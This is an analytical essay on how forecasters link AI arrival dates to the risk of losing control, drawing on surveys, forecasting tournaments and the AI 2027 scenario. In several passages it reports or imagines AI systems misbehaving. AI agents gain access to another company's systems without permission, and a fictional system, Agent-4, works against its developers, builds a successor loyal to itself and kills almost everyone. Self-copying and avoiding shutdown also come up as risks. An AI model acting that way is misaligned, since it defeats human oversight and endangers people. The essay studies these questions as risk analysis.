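The July breaches are the clearest evidence against relying on deployment alone, because OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone giving them access. AI companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so slow adoption elsewhere would do little to limit an AI that was helping to build its own successor.

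A defender of the normal-technology view could reply that the tests were themselves a form of deployment, and that better rules for internal use could have prevented much of the damage. This reply works for systems of that kind, but it depends on people still being able to notice and stop an AI that gains access without permission, which a superintelligence might be able to prevent.

Scher and colleagues also think governing AI's use would be harder than governing its training. A large training run needs thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe when run, governments have to control its use as well, which requires more intrusive monitoring. On this view, the date a company finishes training a dangerous model matters even if nobody has deployed it widely, because there are already fewer ways to control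 it.

### Where effort does the most good

Even if an early date raises the risk, people should not necessarily put most of their effort into preparing for one. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy in a given scenario, and separates this from how likely the scenario is. A high risk leaves more room for improvement, but it may also be harder to reduce.

Let p be the probability of avoiding AI takeover and V the value of the future if people avoid it. Forethought distinguishes two ways to improve the future:

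Value of reducing takeover risk = Δp × V

Value of improving a future without takeover = p × ΔV

Δ is the change a person's work produces. The first formula applies to work such as alignment research, and the second to work that matters only if AI itself doesn't take over, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Under both formulas, work can do more good where takeover is less likely. A person may be able to lower a 60% risk by one percentage point but a 30% risk by two, for instance because she has more time to train colleagues in the second case.

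Forethought considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Later dates give people working on the problem more time to recruit, invest and learn. The effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold from 2027 to 2035. But governments and other institutions would also have more time to start working on the problem, so one more person might make less difference.

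Two people at Forethought, whom the note calls Mia and Will, also estimated V for each date. They each multiplied their probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving influence to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection and cooperation. The products of their probabilities are:

| AI research automated by the end of | Mia's value | Will's value |
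|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.16 | 0.042 |

Forethought printed Mia's 2045 estimate as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting this reduces 2035's advantage over 2045 in her estimates from about 93% to 75%.

Both give the 2035 scenario the highest value. They think an early, fast takeoff makes extreme concentration of power in the United States more likely, while a late one gives China more influence, which they expect to make the future worse. By their estimates, a reduction in takeover risk would have to be about 30% to 55% larger in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as in the 2035 scenario.

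Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may meet that condition, because there would be little time to train anyone else. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, since tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027. For work on improving a future without takeover, it tentatively favours dates around 2045, because it thinks takeover is less likely on that timeline.

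The estimates of V are weak evidence for this advice. Mia calls many of her inputs "illegible guesses", and both say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on another day. The result also depends heavily on their view of China. But the distinction between risk and leverage doesn't depend on the estimates.

Forethought deliberately left out how likely each date is, but anyone choosing what to work on has to consider that too. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Suppose a funder with Mia's values can lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2027 scenario and by two in the 2035 scenario. Her work then does about 2.6 times as much good in the 2035 scenario. If she comes to think that the 2027 scenario is three times as likely as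 the 2035 one, preparing for 2027 becomes slightly better, even though her estimate of the risk in each scenario hasn't changed.

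## What surveys and tournaments show about the link

Researchers have two ways to find out how closely forecasters tie the risk from AI to its arrival date. They can ask the same people how large the risk would be if AI advanced quickly and if it advanced slowly, much as Lifland did in his 2022 thread. Or they can check whether people who disagree about the risk also disagree about the dates.

### Fast and slow progress

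From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), about fast and slow progress, just after the panel had given its AGI dates. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2030, which the institute put to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

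The panel then estimated the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe, meaning one that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The first two columns of figures show the median expert's answers.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

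The ratio of 12.5 deserves little weight because people find it hard to choose between probabilities as small as 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. In a survey connected with the institute's 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Experts are probably less affected than the public by how the question is asked, but it is unclear by how much.

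The figures for 2100 give a rough idea of how far a new timeline should move a panelist's risk estimate. A panelist who thinks one of the two scenarios must happen, and gives the rapid one a 25% chance, would put the overall risk by 2100 at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%. If new evidence then caused a very large change in her timeline, raising the chance of rapid progress to 75%, her risk estimate would double to 8%.

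In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become severe enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first.

Another of the panel's forecasts suggests that such rules could come late. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

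### Why this is not the effect of speed

The table's two columns record panelists' opinions about two imagined worlds. At most one of these can happen, so nobody will be able to check both columns. The fivefold difference between them therefore doesn't show that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely. The institute says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress.

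The two worlds differ in more than speed. AI in the rapid world has reached a level by 2030 that AI in the slow world may not reach this century, so some of the gap comes from whether very capable AI arrives at all. A panelist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine companies racing and governments choosing not to intervene, much as Kokotajlo had to imagine a reason for late arrival when he answered Lifland.

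A rough calculation suggests that the panelists considered more than whether such AI arrives. They probably also thought that AI arriving later would be less dangerous, which fits the reasons they gave. Suppose AI at the rapid scenario's level carries a 10% risk whenever it comes, and weaker AI carries none. The slow world's 2% risk would then imply only a 20% chance that such AI arrives in time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. A few weeks earlier, the panel had put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. That chance must be lower in the slow world, and the rapid scenario sets a higher bar because it includes physical work, but a drop from 80% to 20% seems too large for these differences to explain.

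The question covers catastrophes other than loss of control. People might well count deaths as AI-related if terrorists used AI to design a pathogen, or if a faulty AI warning system set off a nuclear war, even though no AI had escaped human control. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine.

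The question also leaves out some losses of control. For example, a permanent AI takeover that 95% of people survived wouldn't meet the threshold. The panel's numbers are therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk of losing control.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. Participants made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. Outcomes in 2100 will be known too late to award prizes, so the organisers scored the long-range forecasts by how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts.

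The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as at least 10% of humanity dying within five years, was 12%, while the superforecasters' was 2.13%. One possible explanation for the gap is that the superforecasters expected AI to arrive later.

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the participants' forecasts about AI timing. One question asked whether, by a given year, Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. If a catastrophe can happen only after AGI exists, dividing the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of AGI gives an estimate of the risk of catastrophe if AGI is developed.

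| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 6.8 |
| AGI affirmed by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% | 2.2 |
| Implied risk given AGI | 10.9% | 3.6% | 3.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| AGI affirmed by 2100 | 87% | 74.8% | 1.2 |
| Implied risk given AGI | 13.8% | 2.8% | 4.8 |

Differences in AGI timelines explain little of the gap between the two groups' risk estimates for 2100. Both groups thought AGI would probably exist by then, but the experts' estimate of the risk conditional on AGI was still almost five times the superforecasters'. If the superforecasters had accepted the experts' 87% probability of AGI by 2100 and kept their own conditional risk, their overall estimate would have risen from 2.13% to about 2.5%, still far below the experts' 12%.

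Different AGI timelines explain more of the disagreement about 2050, because the experts thought AGI was more than twice as likely by then as the superforecasters did. If the superforecasters had shared the experts' timelines, their estimate would have risen from 0.73% to about 1.6%, which is still about a third of the experts' 5%.

Five AI experts and 27 to 32 superforecasters answered the question about Bostrom. With so few experts, one changing her mind could have moved the 46% or the 87% a long way.

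Dividing medians can also mislead when many people answer. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 1% and 9%, respectively. Their risks of catastrophe given AGI are then 50%, 2% and 10%, with a median of 10%. Dividing the median catastrophe estimate (9%) by the median AGI estimate (50%) gives 18%, almost twice as much.

The superforecasters' AGI forecasts were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, their median estimate for the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%, lower than the 20.5% chance they had given in the tournament that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. Hadshar points out that the survey didn't reward accuracy or include discussion, and it also defined AGI differently. But answers within the survey also conflicted, with about 26% of superforecasters giving AGI by 2070 at least an even chance and about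 38% agreeing that it would arise within 50 years.

### Asking for the conditional risk directly

The same survey asked directly how likely human extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070, so no division is needed to get the conditional probability. The sample was larger, with 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts.

| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 0.225% | 8.9 |
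| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |

Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070 narrows the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six. Most of the disagreement also remained after the division for 2100. The comparison is imperfect because the first row comes from the tournament and the others from the survey, which didn't define extinction.

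Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 closes much more of the gap, because the superforecasters' estimate triples while the experts' barely changes. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how long after AGI a disaster would come.

### Sceptics who expected powerful AI

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to see whether they could work out why. Eleven were experts concerned about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. The other 11 were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

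By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. The participants could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The sceptics and the concerned group hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The researchers defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88%. If the sceptics had adopted the concerned group's forecast of its arrival, their estimate of the risk would have fallen very slightly.

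The groups disagreed sharply about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. This event is much closer to a takeover than to a capability milestone, although people might also hand over that role willingly. The 405-year gap therefore mostly reflects the groups' disagreement about control.

Capability dates may still account for part of the gap, at a higher level of ability. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement:

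- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than humans in all relevant domains
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

The first is a timeline for something like superintelligence. Someone could expect AI to do nearly all office work by 2080 but superintelligence to arrive centuries later, if ever. Rosenberg and colleagues say they need more research on when the sceptics expect superintelligence, so nobody can yet separate the effect of this timeline from the rest of the sceptics' forecasts.

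Some sceptics doubted that cognitive ability would be enough to cause severe harm, which might also take physical capabilities. Others expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people. More generally, the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones after arriving, as when humans reached new continents and many large mammals disappeared.

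The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of bad outcomes, including major population decline and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Because both the period and the outcomes had changed, it is hard to say which mattered more. When the researchers kept the 2100 deadline but asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The longer period therefore probably accounts for much of the narrowing.

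This project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and the economy running would not count. The sceptics' estimate of losing control could therefore be much higher than their 0.12% for existential catastrophe.

### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as autonomously copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close the gap between participants by about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair.

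Arithmetic partly explains such a low figure. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of what she would believe after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% gives a yes a 10% chance. Even if a no would convince her that there was no risk, she can't consistently plan to go above 1.2% after a yes, because 10% of 1.2% is 0.12%. To go higher, she would have to decide that her whole way of estimating the risk had been wrong.

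The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views. The breaches of July 2026 came much closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023. LEAP's survey closed a month before the breaches, so its figures don't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

The answers to questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many capability milestones would have done little to change either group's risk estimate. If that is right, much of the evidence that changes timelines should leave these people's risk estimates roughly unchanged.

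*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) measured this more systematically. The researchers interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers to these questions would affect their forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers scored how informative each question was, as a percentage of its possible maximum.

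A question about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffective scored 6.34%. One about developers having to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of more than $5 million scored 1.59%. A popular question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

The score also depends on how uncertain the answer is, so a milestone that everyone already expects scores low however important it is. A low score therefore doesn't show that human-level AI is nearly irrelevant to the risk. Revenue from deep learning, which partly reflects how fast AI is advancing, scored 1.68%, slightly above the question about power-seeking. The experts in the study seemed to care more than the superforecasters about advanced capabilities and alignment, although McCaslin and colleagues are reluctant to conclude much from such small groups.

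### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%.

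The superforecasters should therefore have expected faster progress than they did, but it is less clear that they should have been much more worried. If they had been certain in 2022 that AGI would exist by 2100, the conditional risk implied by their answers would have put their estimate of a catastrophe at about 2.8% instead of 2.13%. Their mistake about progress would matter much more if the same habit of thought, such as assuming that the world changes slowly, had also made their conditional risk too low, but the benchmark results don't show whether it did.

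Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, which partly offsets the experts' advantage on AI. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their beliefs about long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so this result gives no reason to favor either side of the dispute based on accuracy so far.

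It also doesn't show that accuracy on short-range questions is useless for judging long-range ones. Most of the answered questions had nothing to do with whether people can control AI, and many were about things that change slowly or rarely happen. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending present trends. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%.

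### A general factor of doom

People's forecasts of dates and risk might also be correlated merely because people first decide how grim the future looks and then answer every question to match. Heninger (2022) suspected this in *Against a General Factor of Doom* because of a survey of climate experts. Experts who expected the worst damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate, such as cooling the planet), whereas Heninger would have expected them to be more willing to consider it.

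Heninger thought something similar might be happening with AI. He listed nine questions, including how soon AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, and how hard it is to teach an AI values or enforce good rules on AI research. A pessimist can give the gloomy answer to all of them. Some answers should be correlated, but Heninger argued that it would be surprising if all nine were, and that people should answer each question separately before combining the answers into an estimate of doom.

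Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence, only a vague impression that many people's answers were correlated. He also spot-checked three pairs of questions in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group that studies expectations about AI, and saw no correlation in any of them. In one pair, which was almost exactly about dates and control, researchers estimated the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance of human extinction because people lose control of such AI.

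This is a quick look at a few graphs, not a statistical test. Heninger also thought machine learning researchers were the wrong group to look at, because his suspicion was about people who work on AI safety. But if earlier dates automatically produced higher risk estimates, the graphs should have shown some sign of it even among machine learning researchers.

Kokotajlo replied in the discussion of *Against a General Factor of Doom* that timelines, takeoff speed and risk should be strongly correlated. Short timelines and a fast takeoff both leave people less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes. Someone who believes this will give gloomy answers to several questions even without being generally pessimistic.

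A shared cause can justify a correlation between two beliefs even when neither causes the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI needs only a little more computing power and a few small improvements. She will expect it soon, and may also expect takeoff to be fast and warning signs to be few. All three beliefs follow from one view about how hard AGI is to build, so she would be less consistent if she dropped one and kept the others.

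Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, thought this defence explains some gloomy beliefs but not others. The idea that developers will stumble into AGI with little warning can explain why people expect short timelines and poor chances of getting alignment right the first time. It doesn't explain why the same people often think that even a clear warning wouldn't improve anyone's behaviour, or that weaker AI has almost no strategic importance. Kokotajlo broadly agreed and wanted someone to test how strong the correlations are.

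The commenter leogao said his answers went together because they came from one model of how AI might go wrong. He expected short timelines and put the chance of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. Yet he didn't think teaching an AI a value system would be hard, and he thought designing good rules would be relatively easy, leaving enforcement aside. Someone answering from mood alone would be less likely to make those exceptions.

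The 2022 tournament provides better evidence that something broader than views about AI influences forecasters' estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. An early date for AGI can't easily explain a high estimate of the risk of nuclear war, unless the forecaster expects AI to help cause one.

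Other shared causes could explain the pattern. A person who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has reason to worry about pandemics, nuclear crises and AI. The pattern might also come from how people use numbers, since some assign a 5% probability to almost anything they consider possible and others assign 0.01%. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some participants may have learned their views on several risks from the same community.

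In LEAP's 2026 results, forecasters' pessimism seems to depend partly on the type of harm. The superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller harms. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. Panelists also expected rapid progress to increase some harms more than others. The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be about 1.5 times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, but the risk of a catastrophe by 2050 to be five times as high.

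A correlation across people is also a poor guide to how one person should change her mind. Suppose everyone who expects AGI by 2030 puts the risk at 40%, and everyone who expects it after 2050 puts it at 5%. A forecaster in the later group reads METR's November report on Anthropic and moves her date to 2030. She has no reason to raise her risk estimate to 40% as well, because the others may hold that figure for reasons about alignment that she rejects and that METR's evidence doesn't address. A better guide is the risk she would have given the day before if asked to assume that AGI would come in 2030.

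## Prediction exercises that merged the two

Few surveys collect that figure. Many ask for a single probability that depends on whether dangerous AI arrives, whether people keep control of it, and how bad the result would be if they didn't. Scenarios and company safety rules can also merge two separate quantities by attaching the same date or level of ability to both.

### Three wordings of one question

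AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, which its *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The most quoted question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version specifies "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. A third repeats the general wording but adds a 100-year deadline.

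*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the 2024 survey only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the survey's main figures. Means are in brackets.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
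| Human inability to control AI | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | no separate figure |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) | no separate figure |

For 2024, Portfolio gives a combined mean of 18.2% for the three versions.

The control version describes a narrower event than the general one. Any extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so the narrower event can't be more probable. Yet in 2022 and 2023 the median for the narrower event was twice as high, which is inconsistent if the figures are taken at face value.

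Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least in 2023, when the two means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce). This assumes that AI Impacts assigned the versions at random.

Naming a cause probably makes the event easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect in 1983, when they asked one group how likely a deadly flood was somewhere in North America and another how likely an earthquake in California was to cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, even though any flood that counted for it would also have counted for the first group.

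Some researchers may also have read the control version as a conditional question, which its wording doesn't clearly rule out. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 10% chance that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. Her answer should be 3%, but if she takes the inability to control AI as given, she will answer 10%.

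Either way, nobody can tell from these figures how much of the risk comes from losing control. The control version counts only the cases that end in extinction or something comparably bad, so it isn't a forecast of losing control in general. The hypothetical researcher above, for example, thinks loss of control is ten times as likely as the event in the question.

### What a doubled median means

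The general median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose by only about two points. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents change their answers. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version. Only the control version had a median of 10%, so it must be the one at 51.4%. A difference of at most about ten points in that share was enough to double the median.

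AI Impacts collected the new answers in December 2024. The 10% figure that newspapers quoted in autumn 2026 therefore predates most of the progress that shortened timelines that year, and it predates the July breaches by a year and a half.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts of human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded, while the mean risk on the general risk question rose by half a percentage point. Between 2023 and 2024, the year by which they gave machines even odds of outperforming people at every task moved only from 2047 to 2042, but the mean risk rose by two points. The general question has no deadline, so the larger change in dates could be expected to come with the smaller change in risk if respondents think AI is about as dangerous whenever it arrives. However, different people answered each survey.

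In a fourth question in the 2023 survey, researchers had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would exist, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run outcome. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, an average of 9%, well below the 16.2% they gave without that assumption. This is another odd result, because assuming that such machines exist should normally raise the risk. Having to leave room for good and neutral outcomes may have lowered the answers. In the peer-reviewed version of the results, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors report that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, and the 38% comes from this question.

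Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his objection that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. The differences between versions partly support him, and if others refused for the same reason, the results may be too pessimistic. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted answered in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. But wording explains only a small part of the variation, since the middle 90% of answers to the general question alone ranged from 0% to 70% in 2023.

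### How the event changes when people repeat it

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who answers 10% might mean 1% for extinction and 9% for a future in which people survive but are permanently disempowered.

People who quote the result often leave out disempowerment. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as roughly a "10% chance that this technology kills us all" if development continues. A caption in Gizmodo's report on the 2023 survey gave the chance "that humans will be unable to control AI systems causing human extinction", which includes the cause from the control version but also omits disempowerment. Portfolio was more careful and told readers that the question covered more than extinction.

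The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet combined even more into one event. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper asked 50 researchers and experts about the "downfall of humanity", which it defined as advanced AI causing extinction, or a comparably permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk between 60% and 80%, others called it low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

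Because that question has a 2050 deadline, the answer also depends on when the forecaster expects sufficiently capable AI to arrive. One forecaster might give 5% because she expects people to keep control, and another because she expects nothing capable enough to arrive before 2060. The two would disagree on most questions that matter for policy.

### The researcher survey of autumn 2026

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the survey that the news outlet Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted a slowdown. Adding those who wanted to stop altogether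 could bring the total above half.

Cybernews asked about dates separately. Of its respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. It also asked about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps build a better version of itself, which can then do the same with little human involvement. About 26% thought this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years.

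The question about danger also combined timelines with risk. Researchers rated how plausible it was that a system capable of self-improvement would pose a major risk to humanity in the next five years. About 30% chose "very plausible", 33% "somewhat plausible" and 8% "not at all plausible". A person in the last group may think such a system would be safe, or that nobody will build one in five years. The answers also can't be read as probabilities, since someone can find a 2% risk entirely plausible.

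Cybernews could have avoided this by asking how great the risk would be if such a system existed by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked its panel about rapid and slow progress separately.

Asking about the cause in a follow-up question also helps. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models about the risk using the general AI Impacts wording, then asked each for the most likely primary cause. The median risk was 10%, and 88% of the answers named loss of control over AI. These results are very weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk acknowledges, the models have probably absorbed the published surveys. Multiplying 10% by 88% also doesn't give the risk from losing control, because a model that attributes 40% of the danger to loss of control and 20% to each of the other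 three causes would still name loss of control. To measure the split, a survey has to ask respondents to divide their probability among the causes.

### One path with two endings

The year in the title of *AI 2027* refers to AI capability. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. By autumn 2027, its latest system, Agent-4, far outperforms the human researchers, and staff find evidence that it is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

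The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself, and the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and trains successors whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, but only a very small group of them.

Superintelligence arrives in both endings, only a few months later in the slowdown, but the outcomes are opposite. The text therefore separates capability from control quite well. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the branch point and wrote the most likely way they could see for people to remain in control from there.

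AI 2027 has five supplements, on timelines, takeoff, computing power, security and AI goals. The timelines supplement gives probability distributions over dates. The goals supplement discusses what a system like Agent-4 might want, but it doesn't estimate the probability of either of the scenario's endings. The supplements therefore give no estimate of how likely people are to lose control if an early date proves right.

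A scenario also makes one path easy to remember. Suppose someone puts a 25% chance on full automation of AI research in 2027, and a 60% chance on losing control if it happens then. The chance of both is 15%. A reader who remembers a detailed story of everyone dying in 2030 may take it as the prediction, even though its author considers it very unlikely. The group thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

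The Independent's "doom timeline" label shows how coverage can combine the date of superintelligence with the scenario's ending. Moving the superintelligence forecast to 2034 could have led the group to consider the race ending less likely if it thought people would use the extra years well, but the revised model didn't include that effect.

### What the grading tests

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo in February 2026, compares the scenario's first year with what actually happened. They found that AI had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace on the quantitative predictions, and that most of the qualitative ones were on pace. For example, the scenario had AI agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best published score that summer was about 75%.

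This is a fair test of the early part of the timeline, and few scenario writers submit their work to one. The scenario reaches the branch about 30 months after its publication in April 2025. If progress continued at 65% of that pace, the branch would come after about 46 months, in early 2029. This extrapolation is naive because the scenario expects AI to speed up its own development along the way, and the group's November update suggests that this has begun.

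The grading covers only events before the race and slowdown endings diverge, so even a perfect match with every benchmark prediction wouldn't support one ending over the other. The July breaches are more relevant to that choice than any benchmark score because they show how a real company handled warnings about its own agents. OpenAI's staff saw early alerts and let the tests continue, which resembles the race ending, but the company later shut the agents down.

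At most one of the endings will happen, even once the branch date arrives. If people keep control, that one outcome won't show that the race ending was improbable.

### Two endings for every path

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five paths, each with two possible endings. The paths differ in whether AI research automates itself or levels off, and in whether one actor or many develop the most advanced systems.

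In CFG's scenarios, slow AI progress can still end badly. In the "Plateau" path, AI runs into technical limits by late 2026 and settles into narrow uses. One ending is a "bright winter" in which investors lose money but most people gain useful tools. In the other, a group of researchers removes the protections from a freely available model, criminals use it for waves of automated hacking, and US authorities do billions of dollars of damage while shutting down infected servers.

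The two endings of "Plateau" differ in AI capability as well as in how people handle it, so a reader can't tell how much of the harm comes from each. In the good ending, the leading company's last huge training run gives modest gains, while in the bad one the same run produces far more reliable agents.

On this point *AI 2027* is better designed, because both of its endings start from the same system and depend on what people do with it. CFG better shows that trouble can follow from more than one rate of progress. A scenario set that combined these strengths would give each capability path two endings, one with adequate safeguards and one without, and keep everything before the branch the same.

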